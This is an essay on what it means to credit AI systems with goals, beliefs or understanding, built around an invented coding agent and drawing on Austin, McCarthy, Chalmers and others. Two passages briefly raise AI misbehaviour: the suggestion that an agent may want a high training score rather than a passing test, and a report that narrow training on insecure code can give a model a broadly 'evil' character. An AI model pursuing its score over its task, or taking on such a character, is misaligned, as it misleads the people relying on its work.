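# Attributing goals, beliefs and understanding to AI systems: what "really" and "genuine" add, and which criteria have content

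## What is said when an AI system is credited with goals, beliefs or understanding

People often describe AI systems in the words they use for one another, saying that a chatbot "thinks" the user has made a typing error or that a chess program "wants" to trade queens. Philosophers call such a statement an attribution of a mental state, and they disagree about whether these attributions to machines are true, false or only a convenient way of talking. The dispute is older than today's systems, but large language models have sharpened it because they produce fluent text about their own beliefs and wishes, and because many of them now act on a user's computer as well as answering questions.

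In an invented example, a programmer tells an AI agent to make a failing test pass. The agent looks for a settings file in folder A and finds nothing there. It then searches the rest of the project, finds a copy of the file in folder B, edits it and reruns the test. One observer reads the log and says that the agent believed the file was in A, wanted the test to pass and understood the error message. Another reads the same log and says that the agent did not really do any of these. Because the two agree on every line of the log, it is hard to say what they disagree about.

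### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next more probable. Training on trillions of words in this way produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program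 scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding agent, the score can simply be whether its code passed the tests.

An agent here is a language model joined to a program that carries out commands. The model writes a command, such as one to list the contents of folder A. The program runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model then continues. Anything the settings-file agent "finds" therefore reaches the model as more text.

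This description explains how the network came about, but finding out what it now does inside takes separate evidence. Concluding from the description alone that the second observer is right commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that because pretraining minimised errors in predicting tokens, all the system does is predict tokens, and so it cannot reason. This argument leaves out the later training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete account of what the system does. The description doesn't show that the system can reason, either.

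### What the ordinary words pick out

In everyday explanation, a belief is a state of taking something to be true. It can be false, and it guides action only together with what the person wants. A desire or goal is a state of favouring some outcome. It explains why a person prefers one means to another, keeps going after a setback and stops once the outcome occurs.

If a human colleague had done what the agent did, her behavior would be easy to explain. She looked in A because she believed the file was there and wanted to edit it. When she found the folder empty, her belief changed but her goal didn't, so she searched. The explanation depends on both the goal, which gave her a reason to look for the file, and the belief, which gave her a reason to start with A.

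"Understanding" is a looser word. Someone who understands an error message knows what it means for the task, such as what could have caused the fault and which changes would fix it. Understanding comes in degrees, and people usually judge it by what someone can do beyond the case at hand. The word also has different senses in different disciplines, as Millière and Buckner point out, so when one researcher says that a model understands and another denies it, they may mean different things by it.

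Ordinary usage lets beliefs and desires persist without conscious experience, at least for a while. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France and still wants to finish her degree. It does not follow that something that has never had any experience could have beliefs or desires, and some philosophers deny that it could. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think that knowledge, belief and desire can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding" terms, but that phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be the system) is demanding and calls for more caution. On that view, the first observer can attribute a belief about folder A to the agent without claiming that the agent felt anything when it found the folder empty.

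### Which thing the words describe

The pronoun in "It believed the file was in A" could refer to several things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem in *Where is the Mind?* and note that it arises even for someone who treats mental attributions to machines as a useful fiction.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that the goals and beliefs belong to the trained network, the fixed set of weights, because a model is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The settings file example illustrates the second reason. The weights are the same before and after the listing of folder A comes back empty, so if a belief changed at that point, it was not a belief of the weights. The same weights may also be writing a wedding speech for someone else at that moment.

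The hardware is no better a candidate for the believer. A company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. If the believer were the machine in the rack, we would have to say that one believer looked in folder A and another, a thousand miles away, edited the file in folder B.

The remaining candidates are entities tied to the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation *thread*, a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" to leave open whether it has beliefs in the full sense. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to a reasoning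 model, there are two virtual instances but still one thread, because the second model has taken over the context from the first. If a single model did all the work on the failing test, the two views pick out the same entity, and choosing between them makes no difference to what is said about folder A.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. A network produces each token in a separate run, called a forward pass, and Birch holds that these passes are too loosely connected to form a lasting subject. He thinks only the transcript and the abstract similarity of the weights carry over from one pass to the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. If he is right, no subject lasted long enough to believe first that the file was in A and then that it was not.

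Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one step to the next. Through attention, each new prediction draws on stored intermediate results from every earlier position. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at least twenty times smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance over both Birch's view and the thread. It is less clear how far it counts against Birch. The same weights could recompute all the stored results from the transcript, so he could answer that the links carry nothing the transcript and weights had not already determined. Still, the network uses the stored results to make its next prediction, and if the question is what connects one step to the next, they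 seem the right place to look.

Goals, beliefs and understanding can also be credited to the character a model writes as. Post-training and the developer's instructions lead a model to write as a particular sort of speaker, usually a helpful assistant, but it can write as many others. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how small changes to the opening text and examples produced confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of one programming assistant. On that paper's account, the model was generating a character's lines rather than responding on its own behalf.

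A belief can be reasonable to attribute to the character a network plays but not to the network itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when instructed to be a researcher, answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a researcher. Asked in another role whether it was a large language model, it said that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the experimenters altered its internal activity to push it away from its default assistant character, it said it was not a language model at all. "It believes it is a researcher" might be a fair description of the character in the first exchange. It is a poor description of the network, because changing the prompt so easily changes the answer.

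Attributions to a chatbot differ from attributions to Hamlet, which are true only in the story, because a chatbot can change real files. The settings-file agent changed the copy in folder B, whatever character it was playing, and an explanation of that change has to mention something that exists outside the story.

Beckmann and Butlin add that characters are more robust than the comparison with role-play suggests. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, which they call persona vectors, that correspond to stable profiles of behaviour. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can also give it a broadly "evil" character on unrelated topics. On this evidence, Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates, one tying the mind to a persona within a single conversation and the other to a persona of the model as a whole, but they do not claim to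 have settled which candidate is right. Perhaps no single answer is right for every purpose. In the log of one run, "it" naturally refers to the entity in that conversation, since the looking, searching and editing took place there.

### Deflationism and inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues use *inflationism* for the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and *deflationism* for the denial of that view. Taken strictly, these definitions mean that one accurate attribution would refute deflationism, so someone could reject nearly every attribution anyone has made and still be an inflationist.

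Grzankowski and colleagues intend the distinction as a rough sorting, and they observe that most authors take a side on only one capacity or one class of states. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that language models do not understand meaning, and Søgaard defended the opposite view in 2023. Accepting either position on understanding would not settle what to say about goals. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly sees no good reason in the way chatbots are built to credit them with intention, belief or knowledge. Cappelen and Dever are an exception because they defend machine cognition as a whole, though they stay neutral on consciousness.

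Grzankowski and colleagues favor a modest inflationism. Surveys suggest that many users attribute some degree of mentality to chatbots, and the researchers think this gives a defeasible reason (one that later evidence could overturn) to accept that the systems have beliefs and desires.

So the two observers of the settings-file agent need not belong to rival camps. A third observer could say that the agent has a goal and a belief about folder A, but not credit it with understanding until it had handled the same fault reported in different words. Asking whether someone is a deflationist is therefore less useful than asking what they say about "goal", "belief" and "understanding" separately.

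### Turing, McDermott and McCarthy

Much of this predates language models. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to be worth discussing and proposed replacing it with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Grzankowski and colleagues read the proposal as a warning against the double standard of assuming that a machine cannot think simply because it is a machine.

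Turing's imitation game still stands as a warning, but it has not worked as a replacement for the original question of whether machines can think. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short controlled versions of the test, yet people still argue about whether the models think. The game would not help the two observers either, because both already know that the agent is a machine.

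In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his field's loose use of mental words. He criticized the "wishful mnemonic", the habit of naming a part of a program after the ability one hopes it has. In the central passage, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples. A program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much less impressive if the second node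 is renamed G1073. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Ireson-Paine notes in a short account that borrows the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

Mitchell extends the complaint to how researchers describe finished systems and name their tests. She cites a leading developer of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, who said that it "thought it would win" only near the end of a game. She also cites a benchmark with "Language Understanding" in its title, and argues that programs could outscore people on it by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

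McDermott's original point bears less directly on the settings-file agent, because no programmer labelled any part of it BELIEF. The first observer chose the word after watching what the agent did. But the renaming test is still useful. We can replace "believed the file was in A" with "was in state G0034" and check what in the log supports saying anything more, since the word "believed" sounding right is not a good enough reason to use it.

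John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended using mental words for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considered an ascription *legitimate* when it conveys "the same information" about a machine as it would about a human, and *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities".

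McCarthy gives three reasons for using such words about a program even when one can read all its code. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, simulating it might be a billion times too slow, and talk of beliefs can yield general statements that no finite number of simulations would. He also thought such talk could help with repairs. If a shared computer of the 1970s will not run a user's program, it might believe that he doesn't want to run or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test such guesses while knowing little about the machine's inner workings. A programmer who wanted to stop the agent from looking needlessly in folder A would reason in much the same way, and might check the project's documentation for an out-of-date line.

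McCarthy set conditions on the whole collection of beliefs ascribed to a machine, rather than tying belief to any single piece of behaviour. The collection should include the more obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. Together with the ascribed goals, it should make the machine's behaviour look reasonably rational. If two collections explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is preferred, so no beliefs are ascribed to a stone. The belief about folder A does well by these standards because it explains the agent's first move and is dropped when the listing comes back empty.

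McCarthy's notorious thermostat example is an early case of crediting a machine with belief but not understanding. He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that describing it this way had only a modest benefit, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He added that there was no need to say the thermostat *understands* the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

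The thermostat is a weak case by McCarthy's own definition of legitimacy, though, because saying that it believes the room is too cold conveys far from the same information as saying so of a person. We expect the person to put on a jumper, check the window and say she is cold if asked, but we expect the thermostat only to send a single signal to the furnace. The settings-file agent comes much closer to meeting the definition. From "it believed the file was in A", one could have predicted where it would look, which path it would give if the programmer asked, and that it would look elsewhere if the listing was empty. The sentence may mean more than this when applied to a person. If it also means that she had some conscious thought about the folder, then no one has shown that all of it is true of the agent, and the log can't settle the argument between the two observers.

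## How "really", "genuinely" and "just" change a claim

One observer of the settings-file agent, Ruth, says that the agent believed the file was in folder A. The other, Owen, answers that it did not *really* believe this. Whether Owen has contradicted Ruth depends on what he means by "really", which could be several things. Philosophers were arguing about the related word "real" decades before chatbots, and much of what they worked out also applies to "really".

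### Austin and Bennett on "real"

The best-known account is J. L. Austin's, in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). Austin held that calling something real makes definite sense only if there is some particular way in which it might have failed to be real. Someone who says "that's a real duck" is ruling out a decoy, a toy or a picture, and Austin said he did not know how to take the remark until he knew which of these the speaker had in mind. With most words, he thought, we first learn what it is to be the thing, and that tells us what it is not to be the thing. He thought "real" worked the other way round, and called it a "trouser-word" because its negative use "wears the trousers", meaning that it is the dominant one. *Wittgenstein and Austin on 'What is in Common'* (Al Zobi, 2014) collects the main passages.

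If Austin is right, it is a mistake to look for one feature that all real things share. In *Austin & 'Reality'*, Bynoe (2023) gives the example of a customer who asks for "real milk". The customer may want cow's milk instead of soy, or full-fat instead of semi-skimmed, and nobody can answer without knowing which. Austin grouped "genuine", "authentic" and "natural" with "real", and pointed out that these narrower words suggest what they exclude. A genuine picture is not a fake, and natural silk is not artificial. So "genuine understanding" suggests a contrast with fake understanding, even if nobody has shown that there is any.

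Jonathan Bennett (1966) thought that Austin had conflated several things, and in *'Real'* he separates four uses of "a real F". "That's real coffee!" can be praise, by contrast with bad coffee. "This is a real chop suey" can be a correction, from someone who thinks that most of what people call chop suey isn't chop suey. "A real shambles" just means very much of a shambles. "A real dog" can prevent a misunderstanding, because people also say "it's a dog" of a stuffed or marble dog when the only doubt is which animal it represents.

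When "real" corrects a mistake or prevents a misunderstanding, it doesn't change what has to be the case for the sentence to be true. To be a real dog, a thing has to be a dog. This is the basis of Bennett's most useful criticism of Austin, that he confused the point of adding the word with the truth of what one says with it. People say "real duck" instead of "duck" for many reasons, but what it takes to be a duck stays the same. A listener who doesn't know whether the speaker was thinking of decoys or toys still knows that the speaker has called the thing a duck. *Austin's Mistake About 'Real'* (1974) makes a different complaint, that it is wrong to think criteria govern the separate uses of the word at all, but on either view "real" adds no test of its own.

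Bennett also noticed that "real" and "really" are not interchangeable. Austin's list of things that are not real ducks included a goose of a species that closely resembles a duck. Bennett could find nobody who thought it natural to say "it is not a real duck" on discovering that a bird was such a goose, although many thought they might say "it is not really a duck". "Real" needs a noun, whereas "really" can qualify a whole sentence to mark the difference between what seems to be so and what is so. In arguments about AI, people often ask whether an agent really believes something, but seldom whether it has "a real belief".

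Austin's account still gives us a good question to ask Owen, "As opposed to what?", which is often the quickest way to find out why he added the word. But Owen can make sense even if he has no answer, contrary to what Austin's account suggests. He may simply mean that the agent did not believe the file was in A, in which case he should give Ruth the same reasons anyone should give for a plain denial.

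### Three readings of "it really believed"

Sometimes "really" only adds emphasis. Ruth says that the agent believed the file was in A, someone looks doubtful, and she says that it really did. Her two sentences are true in exactly the same cases. If Owen is denying what she said, he rejects the whole attribution and keeps only the log, which never depended on the word "believed". He could drop "really" without changing his claim.

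Bennett's chop suey example is also a case of emphasis. Owen may stress "believe" because he thinks people have become careless with the word, as a cook may think people have become careless with "chop suey". People often use "genuinely", "literally" and "strictly" for the same purpose. Ruth can tell from the stress that Owen wants a stricter use of "believe", but she still has to ask what that use requires and why she should adopt it.

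On another reading, "really" distinguishes belief from some particular thing that resembles it. Bennett imagines telling a friend who knows about his nightmares that a man scared him last night, and adding "a real man" so the friend doesn't think it was another dream. Owen might be using "really" to prevent a similar confusion. Suppose the developer's instructions make the agent begin every run by writing "I believe the settings file is in folder A". Owen finds this line and says that the agent did not really believe it and was only reciting. He accepts that the agent wrote the sentence, but he explains why it did so without appealing to a belief.

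Ruth can test this kind of explanation by deleting the line from the instructions, running the agent again and seeing whether it still goes to folder A first. If it does, recitation no longer explains the search, and Owen has lost his reason for denying the belief. This doesn't yet show that Ruth is right, because something other than recitation may also look like belief, just as a duck-shaped object that isn't a decoy may still be a toy.

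Speakers can concede more than they intend when they contrast one goal with another. Suppose Owen says that the agent did not really want the test to pass, because it wanted a high score. This is a reasonable claim, and it might be true, given that a program scores such agents in training. But Owen is denying one goal by attributing another, so he has accepted that the agent has goals and disagrees with Ruth only about which ones.

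"Really" causes most of the trouble when it adds a condition to a claim. Someone may say that a man who can order dinner in French does not really speak the language. The speaker accepts that he can order dinner, but means that he falls short of a higher standard, such as being able to follow a conversation between French people. "Really believes" can work in the same way. It may mean "believes firmly", as when we say that a politician really believes his own slogans. It may also mean that the believer could defend the belief, would still hold it next week, or was conscious of it at the time.

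Let B stand for "the agent believed that the file was in A", and C for the added condition. On this reading, "it really believed" means "B and C", and Owen's denial means "not both B and C". Suppose he is right because C is missing. B could still be true. To conclude that the agent had no such belief, he needs another premise, that B can't be true without C. If he has an argument for that premise, he has contradicted Ruth. Otherwise they can both be right, and the agent may have believed that the file was in A without *really* believing it, just as the man in Paris spoke French.

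The premise is easy to miss because "it doesn't really believe" sounds so much like "it doesn't believe". Suppose Owen says that the agent did not really believe anything about folder A because it will have forgotten all about it by the next session. He may well be right about the next session, but Ruth was talking about the few seconds between the first command and the empty listing, and he has not said why a belief has to last longer than that. If someone looks for her keys in the drawer in the morning and forgets by evening where she looked, she still believed that morning that they were in the drawer.

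With "understand", the added condition usually concerns degree. Someone who says "It didn't really understand the error message" may accept that the agent understood enough to fix this fault, and deny only that it could have fixed a slightly different one. Ruth might agree with that without thinking she had lost the argument.

### What Owen can say in reply

None of this makes "really" an empty word, and Owen has two good replies.

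First, mental words are easily used as metaphors. People say that a car doesn't want to start, and nobody needs to correct them, because nobody then treats the car as if it had desires. With a chatbot, some listeners will take the words literally and others won't, and a speaker who adds "but of course it doesn't really want anything" may help both groups. The same disclaimer is fair for McCarthy's thermostat. Finding out whether people who say such things about AI systems are speaking loosely or pretending takes evidence about the speakers. But Owen can fairly use "really" to rule out the metaphor, and then he and Ruth can discuss what remains.

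His other reply is stronger. He may say that C was always part of belief, so he has added nothing, and Ruth has been using the word for something less. If he is right, "really" adds only emphasis, not a condition, and Ruth is wrong. He then has to argue that belief requires C, which he can do without the word "really".

Such an argument would depend on C. Suppose C is a conscious thought about the folder at the time. Ruth can point out that a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which seems a good objection. So Owen weakens the condition and says that the sleeper's belief counts because she is the sort of being who can wake up and think about Paris, and the agent is not. This is a respectable argument about belief, and the sleeper is no longer a counterexample. Ruth may answer that the sleeper's belief matters to us because of what it will lead her to do and say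 once she is awake, and that the agent has something like this too.

Ruth needs an argument as much as Owen does, even though she doesn't use the word "really". If she holds that a state is a belief as soon as it guides action and changes with the evidence, she is making a claim about what is enough for belief, just as Owen is making one about what is necessary.

### Changing the definition in mid-argument

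These words can also be used less honestly, in what is known as the "no true Scotsman" move. In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), Antony Flew described Hamish McDonald, who reads in the paper about a sex maniac in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a man from Aberdeen who has done worse. As *Dissolving Scotsmen* quotes the story, Hamish does not admit that he was wrong, but says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. His first claim was about people from Scotland, so a single man from Aberdeen could refute it, but no news report could refute the second, because he will not count anyone who does such things as a true Scotsman.

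Owen could do the same thing without noticing. Suppose he says that an agent with a real belief about folder A would drop it on finding the folder empty, but that this agent will keep looking there. Ruth shows him the log, in which the agent moves on at once. Owen answers that moving on is not real revision, since a real believer would be surprised. He may have good reasons to think belief requires a capacity for surprise, but this is a new claim, and his original claim about what the agent would do was wrong. If he does not say so, his audience may think the log supported him.

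Not everyone who says "true" or "real" is using Hamish's trick. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish. A biologist who answers that it is not truly a fish, because it has lungs and warm blood, is not cheating, because the biologist's classification existed before the argument and has other uses. *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?* (Anderson, 2017) makes a similar point about context, and counts discussions of classification and definition among the contexts that matter. So when someone adds a condition to belief, it helps to ask when they added it and whether they would have added it if the experiment had gone the other way.

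The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a related habit in 1938, which he called *persuasive definition*. ICAR's *Definition (4)* quotes his account. Many words have both a descriptive meaning and an emotional force, and a persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotional force in order to redirect people's attitudes. In Stevenson's example, two people disagree over the word "culture" while discussing a friend whose education and conversation one of them finds lacking. Whoever defines true culture also decides whether the friend deserves the admiration that goes with the word.

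"Understanding" and "belief" carry much of this force. A sceptic can raise the standard for "real understanding" until only humans meet it, then treat AI systems with the contempt we feel for someone who repeats words he does not understand. If an enthusiast lowers the standard until any program that returns correct answers meets it, he can give those programs the trust we give a colleague who understands. I suspect the enthusiast's version does more damage when somebody is deciding whether to let an agent edit files unsupervised. In both cases, it is sensible to ask whether the contempt or trust is still justified under the new definition.

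### "Just" predicting the next word

Sceptics use "just" about as often as "really". In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect examples, mostly from journalists and bloggers but also from some academics, who describe a language model as "just autocomplete on steroids", "just spicy autocomplete", or a system that "just cranks out words one at a time". They call the reasoning behind these remarks the "just an X" fallacy. The sceptic shows that a language model is an X, such as a text predictor, and concludes that it is *just* an X, although the premises do not contain the word "just". Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it does not follow that he was just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

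This is hard to dispute as a point about validity. It resembles the redescription fallacy, except that X can be any true description of the system, not just its training objective.

Cappelen and Dever consider a stronger version of the argument from "the model is an X" to "the model is just an X", which adds the premise that the model's X-features *completely explain* everything it does. They reply that nobody has shown this premise to be true, or knows how to show it, for language models or for human brains. They also argue that this version begs the question. If "everything it does" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has granted that the model does both. If it leaves these out, the sceptic has assumed that the model lacks the capacities under discussion.

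I do not think a careful sceptic begs the question. Owen can describe neutrally what the agent did. It produced a command to list folder A and, when the listing came back empty, a command to search the project. It then edited the copy in folder B and reran the test. Ruth accepts all of this, and the description neither asserts nor denies that the agent understood anything. If Owen could show that next-token prediction accounts for every step, he would have shown something interesting without assuming his conclusion.

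Cappelen and Dever would probably object that Owen's neutral list leaves out some of the data. They argue at length that a theory of language models should start from observations that include "it understood our question". Owen can reply that he and Ruth disagree about exactly whether the agent understood, so if she counts that as an observation, she assumes her own conclusion.

Owen's argument fails for a different reason. Even if prediction explains everything on the neutral list, that does not make every other description false. Voltages explain every digit on a pocket calculator's display, and the calculator is also adding. Similarly, if neuroscientists could one day explain every movement of a human programmer's fingers by the activity of her nerve cells, we would not conclude that she had never believed the file was in folder A. To justify the word "just", Owen needs a principle that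 a complete lower-level explanation rules out beliefs, and that principle would rule out the programmer's beliefs as well as the agent's.

He may answer that the programmer has experience as well as behaviour for a theory to explain. That may be right, but then the argument rests on experience, and the claim that the agent is a text predictor adds nothing to it.

In everyday use, "just" can rule something out, much like the contrasting use of "really". A doctor who says "it's just a sprain" has ruled out a fracture. So we can again ask Owen what "just" rules out. Some of the people Cappelen and Dever quote have an answer. Cal Newport uses a lot of dismissive language in his *New Yorker* essay on ChatGPT, but he also says that the system keeps no persistent state, has no model of its surroundings that it updates with new information, and does not remember past conversations. These claims are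 definite and could each be false, which makes them much better to argue about than steroids. The settings-file agent is some evidence against the claim about new information, since the empty listing changed what it did next. Finding out whether it has anything worth calling a model of the project would require looking inside the network or designing a better experiment.

### Barring the word

So far we have asked Ruth and Owen what they mean to find out whether they disagree. This often fails, because people can use a word competently for years without being able to define it. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers (2011) offers a method that does not depend on definitions. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does in one sense, because he is first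 north of it, then east, south and west, but not in another, because he is never behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, and once they see this they have nothing left to argue about.

In Chalmers's method, the parties first stop using the disputed word. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was verbal, with one exception, discussed below.

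As a rough guide, a leftover disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it would settle the original. That is, if both people came to agree that the leftover sentence is true, or that it is false, they would then agree about the original sentence too. Chalmers excludes leftover disagreements about how to use a word. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet might stop if they agreed on who has the authority to define "planet", but that would only settle what to call Pluto.

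Chalmers calls his version for questions of the form "what is belief?" the subscript gambit. It gives each party's preferred definition its own label and drops the unlabelled word. Suppose Ruth defines a belief as a state that guides what a system does and says and that changes with the evidence (belief₁). Owen's definition also requires a capacity to think consciously about the matter (belief₂). Ruth and Owen now go through the case again without using "believe", "think", "take to be true" or any near-synonym.

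In one version of their conversation, Owen and Ruth disagree only about whether belief₁ or belief₂ should be called "belief". Owen accepts that the agent had belief₁. He agrees that a line in the project's documentation led it to look in A, that it would have named A if the programmer had asked where the file was, and that this changed when the listing came back empty. Ruth agrees that the agent lacked belief₂, since she never supposed that it could think consciously about anything. They expect the same behaviour from it tomorrow and would give it the same permissions. Chalmers writes of this example, "Not much hangs on the residual terminological question of which is really belief."

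In another version, Owen and Ruth still disagree without using any mental words. Owen says that listing folder A was a fixed opening move, which the agent would have made whatever it had read about the file. Ruth says that the move depended on the documentation. They can settle this by changing the documentation to name folder C and running the agent twenty times. If it goes to folder C in most of the runs, and also writes C into a script that needs the path, Owen will grant Ruth what she meant by "it believed". If it lists folder A every time, Ruth will withdraw her claim. Here Owen's "it didn't really believe" was a prediction, and he might be right.

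Ruth and Owen say the same sentences in both versions, so we can't tell from the sentence "the agent really believed that the file was in A" alone whether an argument about it is verbal. That is why Chalmers says that a dispute is verbal only between particular people, given what else they agree about.

The exception concerns words so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without them. Chalmers's candidates include "conscious", "ought" and "exists". Two people might agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. If they bar "conscious", "experience" and related words, they can no longer state their disagreement, but it would be hasty to conclude that they were only arguing about words. Chalmers calls this a *bedrock* dispute. If Ruth thinks after all that the agent might be conscious and Owen is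 sure that it is not, they may have reached one, though it is about consciousness and no longer about belief.

Owen could say that belief itself is bedrock. Chalmers leaves room for this, since he mentions that some philosophers would add intentional states (states that are about something, as beliefs are) to his list. The metaphysician Kit Fine holds a comparable view about the word "real". As Bynoe describes it, Fine thinks a philosopher can accept that there are tables in the next room and still ask, in a clear sense unrelated to toys or mirages, whether there *really* are. Similarly, Owen could accept everything that Ruth says in other words and still doubt that there is really a belief there. But this doubt applies to the programmer's beliefs as much as to the agent's, unless Owen can name a difference between them that matters. If he names one, he and Ruth can discuss it without the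 disputed word.

Another objection is that words sometimes matter, and Chalmers agrees. Whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture" may be partly a question about language, and people's lives can depend on the answer. If a contract makes a company liable for whatever its software "knew", a court has to decide what "knew" covers, even if both sides agree about everything that happened inside the machine. But the court would be deciding how to apply the word in that contract, without learning anything more about the software.

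### What to ask of a criterion

A criterion is a condition that someone offers as a reason for making or refusing an attribution. Arguments about AI use many criteria, and the four requirements below help show which ones have content. None of the philosophers above presents these requirements as a list, but each one guards against a mistake already discussed.

1. One can state the criterion without the contested word or a synonym for it.
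2. There is some possible finding on which a system would fail it, and some possible finding on which a system would pass.
3. It holds humans, animals and machines to one standard.
4. Meeting it predicts something beyond the test for it.

The first requirement is that a criterion must explain the disputed word without using it or a synonym. Chalmers bars the disputed word to test a dispute, and the same test can be applied to a single claim. "An agent understands an error message if it genuinely grasps what the message means" fails, because "grasps" is a synonym for "understands" and "genuinely" only suggests that something else is fake. "An agent understands an error message if it can say which of two changes would remove the error before it has tried either" passes.

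The second rules out Hamish's true Scotsman. It applies to generous criteria as well as strict ones. If Ruth would find a belief behind anything the agent might have done, including opening folders at random, her attribution is as uninformative as a denial that no log could overturn.

The third comes partly from Turing's warning about double standards and partly from the lesson of the programmer's nerve cells. If a condition on belief implies that she, or a person asleep, has no beliefs, something is wrong with the condition. Applying the same standard to everyone can still involve different tests. Nobody can ask a crow to write a script, and an agent that has read most of the internet may need harder questions than a child does, because it is more likely to have met the easy ones already. That reason would apply equally to a student who had seen the exam paper, unlike the mere fact that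 the agent is a machine.

The fourth requirement distinguishes having a capacity from passing a test of it. Suppose an agent counts as believing that the file is in A if it answers "A" when asked. If we can't use its answers to predict where it will look or which path it will write into a script, then saying that it has the belief only means that it gave the answer. Chalmers suggests asking which roles we want belief to play and which states can play them, instead of asking what belief is. If meeting a criterion lets us predict nothing beyond the test itself, the state it identifies plays practically no role.

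These requirements favour criteria that experimenters can use, and someone who holds that nothing has beliefs unless it is conscious may fairly complain about that. This view meets the first requirement and can meet the third. It has trouble with the second and the fourth, since no agreed finding would show whether an AI system is conscious, and it is unclear what else we should expect of a system that met the condition. The view might still be true, but in that case an experiment with the settings-file agent will not decide between Ruth and Owen, and Owen would do better to defend the link between belief and consciousness than to cite anything in the log.

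## Whether people mean these attributions literally: language tests and surveys

Owen's claim that people use mental words as metaphors is partly about what other speakers mean. If a user who says "ChatGPT understood my question" means no more than a driver who says her car doesn't want to start, Ruth can't count that user as agreeing with her, and Owen has no mistake to correct. If the user means it literally, she could be wrong, just as someone who calls a bat a bird is speaking literally but is wrong.

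### Four tests for loose talk

Cappelen and Dever's argument for AI minds starts from the observation that people judge chatbots to understand and answer questions. The argument depends on people meaning this literally, so Cappelen and Dever spend much of a chapter on the suggestion that such remarks are loose talk. Loose talk is saying something close enough to the truth for the purpose, as when someone says that dinner will be ready in an hour and everybody knows she doesn't mean exactly 3,600 seconds.

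Cappelen and Dever's main test is whether a speaker backs down when challenged. In one dialogue, a man complains that his refrigerator is angry with him because the ice machine keeps turning off. A friend asks whether a refrigerator can get angry, and he says no, he only meant that the ice machine isn't working properly. In another, a programmer says that ChatGPT found the error in her code in no time. When a friend asks whether it really found the error, she says yes, and adds that it pointed to the line with the syntax mistake and suggested the right fix. Cappelen and Dever conclude that she was not speaking loosely, since people who speak loosely know they are doing so. They accept that standing by a claim when challenged is not decisive evidence that the speaker meant it literally.

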